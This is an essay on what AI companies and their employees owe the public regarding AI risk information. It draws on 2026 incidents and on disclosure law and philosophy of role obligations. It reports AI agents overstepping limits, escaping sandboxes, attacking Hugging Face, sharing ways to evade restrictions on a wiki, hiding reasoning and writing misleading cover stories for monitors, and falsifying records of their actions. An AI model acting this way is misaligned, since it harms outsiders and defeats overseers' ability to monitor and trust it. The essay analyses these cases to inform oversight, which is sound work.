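# What AI Developers Owe Their Employers and the Public on Risk Information

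## Who knows about the risks of AI systems

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or models, that write text and software and can carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. A model doing such a task is called an agent. AI developers are the employees and contractors who build, test or manage these systems, and the AI company is the organisation that employs them and owns the systems. AI developers learn things about the dangers of their systems that outsiders do not know, and their employers often require them to keep silent. Current and former employees of AI companies objected to this requirement in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter.

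Risk information means facts, test results or informed judgements about harm that an AI system has caused or could cause, or about how well its safeguards work. Safeguards include training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, software that monitors its actions, and the sandbox, a closed-off environment where testers run it. Statutes and policy papers often use "developer" to mean the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses "foundation model developers" to mean firms.

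### Kinds of risk information

Some risk information concerns past incidents. In May 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents began writing on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and turned the site into a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks by then.

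A test can also reveal a dangerous capability before it harms anyone. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a model it had not yet released. It confirmed the rating when it released the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the rating means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human guiding the individual steps.

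Astra also illustrates a weakness in safeguards. Companies monitor many models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI found in its own evaluations that Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). This makes one method of catching misbehaviour less effective, but it does not show that Astra behaves worse. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text, and found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI concluded that audits need methods that do not rely on the chain of thought alone.

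The clearest example of an internal forecast comes from the energy industry, where companies internally documented the risks of climate change with simulations that predicted several future harms. Bommasani and colleagues describe those harms as speculative yet potentially irreversible, and argue that independent assessment of them could have helped policymakers act. The equivalent at an AI company would be an estimate of what its next model will be able to do, or of when its current safeguards will stop working.

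Some of the evidence is personal opinion. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote in posts reported by Fortune (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intellect and builds its own successors. Another Fortune article (2026) reports the view of a researcher named Marks that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is an opinion about other people's opinions, which a survey of staff could test.

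How well outsiders can check information about AI risks depends on the kind of information. Investigators can check an incident against server logs, and an assessor with access to the model can repeat a test. Nobody can confirm a forecast until its date arrives. An opinion may reveal no secrets, but its value depends on what the person who holds it has seen, which the employer often wants to keep confidential.

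### Why insiders know more

AI developers' staff know more about the risks than outsiders do, partly because they can use models that outsiders cannot. In August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains. Staff can learn about risks by using such a model every day. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access to the model. Staff who worked with it knew about risks that an outsider could not have learned about from the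 test results, even with a complete set.

The tests produce far more information than the companies publish. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026. In these incidents, models had got round restrictions, escaped sandboxes or tried to avoid monitoring, and many of the cases were not public. The total includes both successful and unsuccessful attempts, some of the testing deliberately provokes misbehaviour, and most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm. The total also reflects the volume of testing, since companies make hundreds of thousands of runs or more. For example, according to Anthropic's published safety document for Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs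 of one test, in which it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, 100,000 such runs would yield 1,500 attempts.

Incidents outside the laboratory may also go unreported. OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after Reuters had published its story, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. Nolan found that no American legislation required the company to disclose it. The European Union's AI Act does require providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious ones within two days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. A legal duty to report can therefore inform a regulator without informing the public. On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting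 model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or worrying model behaviour from the previous six months.

AI companies largely decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In October, Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, they alone decide this, which is a slight overstatement. Outsiders discovered the wiki edits, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted. But the researchers could find the wiki edits because the agents had left them on the open internet, and a failure that stays on a company's own computers leaves no such trail.

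Insiders do not know everything either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted in September that the company's review of its agents' activity was going more slowly than he wanted. A tester may know her own results in detail but little about what other teams have found.

### What employees said in November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. In internal tests, the models reportedly proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Sources also said that the most advanced models had shown patterns of hiding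 their reasoning entirely, or of writing a misleading "cover story" for their human monitors.

Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Employees with direct knowledge of what release would mean told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety.

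An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. In the replies Axios printed, neither company disputed that many employees hold these beliefs.

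The account is good evidence that serious alarm exists inside both companies. It is weaker evidence of how widespread the alarm is, because "many" is vague and the sources chose to talk to a reporter. It also mixes several kinds of risk information, including a test result (a model wrote a misleading chain of thought) and a prediction about people (executives will choose profit). Someone with access could check the test result, but readers outside the companies must take both claims on trust.

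### Whose duty, and to tell whom

An AI company and an AI developer can have different duties concerning the same fact. The company can repair or withdraw the model and can assemble what all its teams know, though it may lose customers or help a competitor by disclosing a risk. The developer usually controls none of this. She has the information because her employer trusted her with it, and she has probably signed a promise to keep it confidential. She may lose her job if she speaks. A company's duty to tell the public something therefore does not imply that each of its employees must, or even may, do so. The EU's reporting rule, for example, binds the provider of the model. A provider that misses the deadline has broken the rule, but this does not settle what its engineers should do. A developer's promise of confidentiality binds her, not the company, so the company needs its own justification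 for keeping the public uninformed.

Staying silent also differs from deceiving. According to Congressman Pat Ryan, he and a colleague asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases like its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software, and OpenAI refused to answer. After a refusal, the questioners know they lack an answer and can press harder or look elsewhere. A false "no" would have given them a reason to stop. The tobacco industry did both. Bommasani and colleagues recount that manufacturers failed to disclose evidence of health risks, and that in 1954 they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty while their privately funded research reinforced the link between tobacco and disease. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. A reason that excuses silence may not excuse deception. It is harder to judge a company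 that publishes true statements about its safeguards but leaves out the one result that would change how people read them.

Disclosure does not require publication. Information can go to five kinds of recipient, each able to do different things with it. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 provides an example for each, with details drawn from Reuters, Nolan's September and October articles, and OpenAI.

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Example from OpenAI in 2026 |
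|---|---|---|
| Colleagues and the board | Order a repair, delay a release, stop training | Some investigators pressed inside the company for a wider inquiry into agent activity |
| An outside assessor | Check the company's account independently | METR and Redwood Research, two safety research groups, had six days of access after the Hugging Face attack |
| A regulator | Demand answers, enforce the law | The company sent the European Commission a report on the wiki incident |
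| The people at risk | Protect themselves | The company alerted more than 100 organisations to misaligned agent activity |
| The general public | Judge the company, choose other products, press for new laws | The company published six reports on model behaviour |

In four of the five rows, the company chose to disclose the information or complied with a law. An employee who approaches the same recipients without permission may be dismissed. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

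### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a tester at an AI company examines a model that is already in public use. In 6 of 200 trial runs, the model switches off the software that monitors it. She reports this to her managers, who take it seriously and plan a fix that will be ready in eight weeks. The model stays on sale until then, and they tell her to say nothing outside the company.

Her test result reveals a weakness in safeguards. Six in 200 is 3%, but with so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be between about 1% and 6%. She does not know how often those conditions arise in ordinary use. If her trials resembled Anthropic's sandbox test, in which the model could finish its task only by escaping, they may almost never arise. She has no evidence that anyone has been harmed, but harm would be harder to detect where the monitoring is off.

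Her managers' instruction allows her to tell colleagues and the board, but not the other four recipients. It doesn't change the company's own duty. She might be right to stay silent even if the company is wrong to, for instance if it ought to warn customers who rely on the monitoring. If one of those customers asks during the eight weeks whether the monitoring works, the company would go from withholding information to deceiving the customer by answering with an unqualified "yes."

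Her managers might cite her contract, the company's commercial interests, loyalty, or the danger that publicity would show attackers what to exploit. Each of these could justify withholding the exact method from the public without justifying hiding the fault from a regulator. Both her case and the real ones raise the question of which reasons justify withholding which information, and from whom.

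## What the public can claim to be told

Keeping information from the public needs a justification only if the public has some claim to know it. Four arguments support such a claim against AI companies, based on consent, self-protection, democratic control, and responsibility for a danger one has created. Each concerns what the company owes, and applying any of them to an individual employee requires further argument.

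### Consent

Doctors may not treat patients who have not agreed to the risks. The argument from consent extends this rule to anyone a company puts at risk:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk without their consent.
2. Nobody can consent to a risk they do not know about.
3. AI companies expose people to serious risks.
4. Many of these people do not know about the risks, and the companies do.
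5. Therefore AI companies must tell these people about the risks or stop exposing them.

The conclusion allows the company to withdraw a faulty model instead of announcing the fault. Telling people about a risk may also not be enough, because someone who hears about it and objects has not consented.

The premise that exposure always requires consent is too strong. Every driver exposes pedestrians to some chance of death without asking them. Most people accept this because the chance is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and the same rules bind all drivers. A more careful premise would require consent only for unusually large risks, or for risks to people who get little in return. That would still cover Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026 during tests that Hugging Face had no part in.

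A customer can know enough to accept that a model sometimes disobeys instructions without reading its test logs. But a general notice that AI makes mistakes would not cover the fault in the invented case, where the model switched off its monitoring in 6 of 200 runs, though customers relied on it.

The main objection to the argument from consent is that people cannot consent individually to a risk spread over millions. If a company needed permission from everyone whom a large cyberattack might harm, any one of them could stop it, and the same rule would close every power station. Individual consent is still possible when the risk falls on identifiable people, such as customers, but for a risk to everyone the nearest substitute is a decision by an elected government. The government also has to know about a risk before it can knowingly accept it. For society-wide risks, the argument from consent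 therefore depends on the argument from democratic control.

### Self-protection

1. Anyone who can help others avoid serious harm by telling them something, at little cost, ought to tell them.
2. AI companies know things that would help others avoid serious harm from their systems.
3. Telling them would cost the companies little compared with the harm.
4. Therefore AI companies ought to tell the people whom the information would help.

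On this argument, a company has no greater duty to warn than a stranger who notices smoke. The information's usefulness depends on who receives it. An organisation that learns an agent has used its passwords can change them and search its systems for damage. Customers in the hypothetical case could keep sensitive work away from the model for eight weeks. Someone who reads that an unreleased model hides its reasoning can do almost nothing to protect herself. The argument therefore supports notifying particular people promptly more than it supports general publication.

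The premise about cost is open to dispute, because a warning can lose a company a great deal of business. Some of that loss should carry little weight, since a customer who leaves when she learns of a fault had been paying for protection she was not getting. But a warning also harms the people it is supposed to protect if it teaches attackers what to exploit.

People also ignore constant warnings. If companies sent a notice about each of the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation in September 2026, and only one in a thousand called for action, most recipients would soon stop reading. This is a good reason to send few alerts, but not a reason to avoid a public register of incidents, which people can consult when they choose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on other safety-critical fields to argue that incident reporting could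 help people learn from failures and hold organisations to account. Neither benefit requires the public to read every entry.

### Democratic control

1. Citizens are entitled to a say in the rules for activities that put the public at serious risk.
2. They cannot use that entitlement well without knowing roughly how large the risks are and how well companies control them.
3. For advanced AI, the companies hold much of this information, and nobody else can supply it.
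4. Therefore AI companies owe citizens this information.

Voters govern nuclear power without reading reactor logs. They leave the details to inspectors, but they know that the inspectors exist and can find out how often plants fail. Legislators are still deciding what kind of inspectors AI should have. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that policymakers and the public currently have too little information to measure or govern the risks of models that companies use internally.

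The conclusion does not follow directly from these premises. A right to a say in the rules is primarily a right against the state, and citizens could exercise it by electing legislators who force companies to disclose. On this view, until such a law exists, a company has only the narrower duty not to obstruct the people who would write it. Even by this standard, OpenAI's refusal to tell two members of Congress whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face attack is hard to defend. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

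Democratic control requires a readable account of what the model did, how often, under what conditions and what the company changed, together with independent experts who can check it. It does not require raw test results. Some object that the public cannot interpret these, and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports this objection. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analysed about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. These specialists had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and they missed some of the agents' errors for a while. Voters could do nothing useful with so much text. A bare figure such as "6 of 200 runs" could also mislead people, which is a reason to publish the test conditions with it.

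### Responsibility for a danger one has created

1. Someone who creates a danger must protect others from it, even at a cost that would excuse a bystander from helping.
2. AI companies create the dangers of their models.
3. If a company cannot remove a danger before it reaches people, protecting them includes warning them.
4. Therefore AI companies must warn the people their models endanger, even at considerable cost to themselves.

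A passer-by who sees a hole in the road ought to tell someone, but may have a good excuse for hurrying on. The workers who dug the hole must fence it off even if they are busy. The argument from having created the risk is therefore stronger than the one from self-protection, which applies only where telling people is a small burden.

A company bears some responsibility for harmful acts its agents chose without direction from staff, though it is less culpable than a hacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed", but by its own account, OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards and without the chain-of-thought monitoring it used elsewhere. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also expects other companies' models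 to reach comparable capabilities soon, but that would not excuse its own role in this incident.

Under this argument, a company that fixes a fault before releasing a model may not owe the public a warning. The company in the invented case cannot claim this exemption, because it keeps selling the faulty model for eight weeks.

### Whether telling a regulator is enough

A regulator can keep commercial secrets, employ people who understand test data and, if the law allows, order a company to act. Telling only the regulator satisfies the arguments from self-protection and from responsibility for a created danger when the regulator can remove the danger and the people at risk could do nothing themselves. This is usually the case with worrying results from an unreleased model. If passwords are stolen, however, the regulator cannot change them for their owners, so both arguments require the company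 to notify the owners directly, but not to make an announcement to everyone. The argument from consent requires the company to tell customers before they rely on the model.

Of the four arguments, only democratic control generally supports telling everyone, and it supports giving them a summary, not the full data. Regulators can be understaffed or too close to the companies they oversee, and voters cannot notice this if regulators and companies share information only with each other. For example, the European Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report on the wiki incident, so the public could not tell whether the company had reported promptly.

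### How OpenAI disclosed its incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face attack grew out of messages that OpenAI's agents left one another on an internal server for software packages. According to OpenAI's chronology, the first message dates from 12 May. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using this improvised message board and gaining unauthorized internet access. On 4 July heavy agent activity crashed the server. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and their team erased it only as a side effect of rebuilding the server. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

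Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company notified Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of discovering it, but roughly eight weeks after its staff first saw warning signs. It concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. A duty to disclose would have helped little here without a duty to pass warnings on inside the company. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues in September.

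The details took longer to come out. On 24 July the company promised to publish a technical report after a thorough review but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. OpenAI published the 37-page report on 26 August.

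On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research published their own findings. They had agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July for a two-day visit, which OpenAI extended to six days so they could examine more data. They took no payment from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The extra days led the researchers to expand and revise their report substantially, which supports OpenAI's case for finishing a review before publishing details.

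OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The researchers could answer seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added, about a period ending on 13 July. They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text except the general scope and terms, though they stated that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. The terms excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Nine days after the report appeared, outsiders revealed the wiki incident, which was evidence of such a pattern. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had by then known about the wiki for weeks. If so, they knew about it when the report came out.

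OpenAI's agents had been writing on the wiki since mid-May, but the company did not publicly confirm this until 5 September, almost four months later. Accounts differ on how long it had known. In September, Nolan reported that unnamed employees had known for weeks and said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. In October, Nolan wrote that the company had reportedly known for months. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial does not cover the claim about executives.

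Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints OpenAI's explanation. The company said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because it affected outsiders' security. It had historically treated misalignment, a model's failure to follow human intentions, as a research question to discuss in publications. It considered the wiki incident similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared, and said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such cases.

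The distinction has some basis. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026), so few people had reason to protect themselves. But the incident was more important than the harm to the wiki suggested. Agents had coordinated on the open internet and shared ways to get around their restrictions, weeks before other agents did something similar and attacked a company. Voters deciding how to regulate AI had good reason to want to know that. OpenAI itself accepted that its disclosure practices "need to expand".

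OpenAI's notices to other organisations came closer to giving them the information they needed to protect themselves. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on its models' activity. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four Australian government bodies were among them. OpenAI explained that some models had gone online in ways it did not intend, or had lacked restrictions that it now thinks they should have had (Prokerala, *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents*, 2026). It said the Hugging Face attack remained the most severe case it had found. By the time its notice came, an organisation whose website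 the agents had misused in the spring could check for damage but could no longer prevent it.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all separate what companies must publish from what they must report to an authority. New York amended its act in 2026 to follow California's more closely. The EU Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code specifies how many days they have.

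| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | The same thresholds | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
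| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments | Similar documents | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Who receives incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
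| Deadline for a first incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

Under SB 53, a company that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must still report incidents and publish a shorter report on each new model. The largest companies must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services is to publish anonymised annual summaries of them.

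These thresholds exclude much of what happened in 2026. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve injury, death or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might meet that description, since some of the agents learned to falsify records of their actions, but a company could argue otherwise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover the Hugging Face and wiki incidents.

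The European rules have a similar gap. The Code allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of these categories. It also notes that OpenAI had signed the Code, which weakens the company's claim that no clear reporting standard existed. OpenAI did report the wiki to the European Commission.

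All three sets of rules send details of incidents to an authority and give the public mostly policies and summaries of tests. This suits dangers that a regulator can remove, but leaves voters with little evidence of how often safeguards fail. Charnock and colleagues propose a way to narrow this gap for models that companies use internally. Companies would publish only broad summaries, such as the kinds of task these models perform, and give regulators or trusted outsiders the sensitive details, such as how much autonomy the models have. The proposal also addresses companies' commercial worries, except that, as Charnock and colleagues admit, it cannot fully protect a company whose practices would look bad if people knew about them. Those are the cases in which democratic control gives the public its strongest claim to be told.

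### The auditors promised for the end of 2026

Outside auditors could check whether a company's summaries are accurate. On 3 December, Reuters reported a White House statement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire such auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

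An auditor's findings go to the company that hired it, and outsiders have no right to read them unless the contract, the coming standards or a law provides for wider disclosure. If the government received the findings, it could question the company about faults, but voters would still have to take the government's word for the results. The METR and Redwood investigation shows one way to inform the public as well. Its researchers published their findings, described the limits on their work and marked what OpenAI had removed. The investigation also shows why the terms of an audit matter, because auditors who may examine only the incidents a company chooses could report accurately on all of them and still miss another incident like the wiki.

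## Whether a job can change what a person morally owes

The public's claims to risk information are against AI companies, so an employee who helps keep that information secret could accept every claim and still say that telling the public is not her job. That answer works only if a job can change what a person morally owes. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, often using lawyers as the test case because lawyers keep secrets that most people would feel bound to reveal.

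### Where role obligations get their force

In "Role Obligations" (1994), the philosopher Michael Hardimon defined a role obligation as "a moral requirement, which attaches to an institutional role". The role's function determines what the obligation requires, and the role gives the obligation its moral force. A bus driver must finish the route because she is the driver, but ordinary morality forbids her to lie whatever her job is. Hardimon considered role obligations central to morality, according to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople.

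Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, rejects Hardimon's account. A gang of burglars can give a lookout the duty of warning them about the police, but nobody thinks he is morally bound to do it. For Simmons, a role morally binds people only for reasons outside the role, such as a promise they freely made when they took the job. Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, gives institutions a larger part in creating obligations, but also denies that every duty an institution assigns is a moral one. On Moreau's view, a moral obligation must at least be compatible with treating everyone's life as equally valuable.

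An AI developer has role obligations on any of these accounts, since she accepted the job and probably promised confidentiality. On Hardimon's definition, what she owes depends on the purpose of her job, which for a tester is to find faults so that someone deals with them. On Simmons's view, it depends on what she promised and whether that promise still binds her when other people are in danger. An employer's order to stay silent does not settle what she owes on either view.

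Roles become more troubling when they require people to ignore considerations that would normally be decisive. Richard Wasserstrom raised this worry about lawyers in "Lawyers as Professionals" (1975). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 25* lecture notes quote his description of the lawyer as "an amoral technician" who serves a client's lawful aims whatever their moral worth. Wasserstrom also gave an example closer to AI, the scientist who pursues knowledge, for instance in atomic theory, without considering what others will do with it. He put the burden of proof on anyone who defends such behaviour.

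Alan Goldman proposed a test for meeting that burden in *The Moral Foundations of Professional Ethics* (1980). He calls a role "strongly differentiated" if the people in it may, or must, ignore or discount moral considerations that would otherwise be overriding. A role can justify this only if its institution serves an important moral purpose that people in the role would defeat by deciding each case on its merits. Judges are the best candidates, because if each judge applied only the laws she agreed with, nobody could know what the law required. Goldman thought that most roles fail the test, and a tester's role probably does too, because an AI company could still function if employees reported serious dangers to an authority, even though it could hardly function if they published every result that worried them.

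Arthur Applbaum is more sceptical still. Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, quotes his conclusion that roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions to do what otherwise would be prohibited". Giving an act a professional name does not make other descriptions of it false. A lawyer engaged in what she calls zealous advocacy may also be trying to make a jury believe something she thinks is false. Similarly, an AI developer who protects confidential information may also be hiding a fault from people who rely on the product.

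Applbaum's objection is weaker against silence than against deception. Ordinary morality lets people keep most of what they know to themselves, so an AI developer doesn't usually need special permission to stay silent. She does need it when an outsider with the same knowledge would have a duty to warn someone.

### Luban's chain of justification

David Luban, in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), describes what a person in a role would have to show to justify an act that ordinary morality condemns. Wasserman (1990), in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?*, quotes the argument, which has four steps:

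1. The institution is morally good.
2. The institution needs the role.
3. The role needs the obligation.
4. The obligation needs the act.

Luban's example is a logistics officer for a famine charity who must get trucks from a powerful local boss. She overhears him sending someone to commit a murder, and he tells her she will lose the trucks if the victim is warned and escapes. Luban thinks she could justify staying silent, because the trucks will save many lives. An anthropologist in the same village who needed the boss's help with research could not justify it, because the research is worth less than a life. The justification for the act therefore depends on the good that the institution does, and it weakens if any step connecting the act to that good is weak.

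In the invented case, the tester must say nothing outside the company during the eight weeks the company needs to repair the model that switched off its monitoring. At the first step, the company can point to real benefits, such as help with programming and research. But these benefits depend on what customers do with the model. If rivals sell similar models, the company also cannot claim that the world would lose much if some customers left for eight weeks. In a passage reproduced in *Lawyer Distinguished From Other Professionals*, Wasserstrom drew a similar contrast between trying to cure disease, which is "intrinsically good", and trying to win every lawsuit, which is not.

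The next step, justifying her job, is easy because a company that sells AI models plainly needs testers. But it needs them to find faults, so this step does not yet justify her silence.

The third step gives some support to staying silent. Testers see unreleased models and learn how to defeat safeguards, and a company would give fewer people that access if any of them might publish what they saw. The role therefore requires some duty of confidentiality, but not one broad enough to hide every fault from everyone. The METR and Redwood researchers, for instance, examined OpenAI's internal data and still published their findings. A duty to protect attack methods and product plans would give the company most of what it needs.

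The purpose of confidentiality supports not telling the public exactly which conditions trigger the fault, since attackers could use them, but it does not support keeping the fault itself from a regulator or from customers.

Wasserman finds the word "required" ambiguous in this last step. The charity officer's silence is required in the sense that she can't get the trucks without it. Other acts are required only in the sense that a rule prescribes them, and breaking the rule might not defeat its purpose. The tester's orders prescribe silence, but her colleagues could finish the repair just as well if a regulator knew about it.

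Wasserman also objects that a single breach rarely harms an institution noticeably. If so, Luban's argument will almost never excuse an act that ordinary morality forbids. A defender of strict rules can reply that people judge their own cases badly, and that the rule would collapse if everyone made exceptions. Wasserman accepts this as a reason for legislators to write strict rules, but denies that it settles what the person in the role should do when breaking the rule would clearly be better.

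Like the legislator, an AI company drafting confidentiality terms can foresee that employees will misjudge some results. But it can also write an exception for reports to a regulator, so it cannot use the strictness of its own rule as an excuse. The tester has to decide under the rule as it stands. Because she could be wrong, she has good reason to ask colleagues to check her reading of the results before she goes outside the company, but her fallibility is a poor reason to stay silent once they have confirmed them.

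The tester's promise of confidentiality gives her a reason to stay silent that does not depend on the chain. Wasserman makes this point about lawyers, who may owe a client silence because they promised it, even if the justification for the legal system is weak. Wu (2025), in *Ross, Moral Intuitionism, and the Role-Differentiated Amorality of Lawyers*, treats promise-keeping as one of what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which always carry weight but can give way to stronger duties. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should break that promise if a person who has been shot needs their help. Wu concludes that lawyers stay within ordinary morality when they act for a client, because it already includes such conflicts. By the same reasoning, the tester has to weigh her promise against the danger to customers.

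### Adding, blocking or filtering reasons

Under Luban's approach, people in roles weigh everything at stake. Russell uses a case from Canada to argue that this is sometimes a mistake. In November 2007, inspectors found that the nuclear reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators for its cooling pumps. The reactor was one of a few in the world that made medical isotopes, and hospitals soon began running short. Linda Keen, the head of the nuclear safety regulator, kept it closed. She put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than international standards allow. Ministers pressed her to consider the shortage, and she answered that the law allowed her to consider only safety. Parliament then passed emergency legislation to restart the reactor, and the government later removed her from her post.

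Russell thinks that Parliament was right to reopen the reactor and that Keen was right not to. Whether both can be true depends on how a role affects a person's reasons, and Russell compares three models of this.

On the balancing model, a role only adds reasons, which a person must weigh against all the others. Keen should then have considered the isotope shortage, and if it mattered more than the extra risk, she made the wrong decision. The tester would weigh her promise and the harm to her employer against the danger to customers. Because the sample is small, no harm is known and a repair is on the way, she might reasonably decide not to tell the press. Hiding the fault from a regulator would be harder to justify. The model would be difficult for her to apply, however, because she has to weigh facts about the whole company when she may know only her own part of it.

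On the shielding model, a legitimate role has its own moral code, which blocks every reason from outside the role. If the tester's role is legitimate, she must follow its rules, though she may argue inside the company for changing them. This model easily explains Keen's conduct, but it has trouble explaining limits on the shield. Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant, insisted that outsiders should not judge officials without regard to their roles. Yet he also held that officials must be honest and must not cause gratuitous hurt. Russell points out that a complete shield doesn't allow such exceptions.

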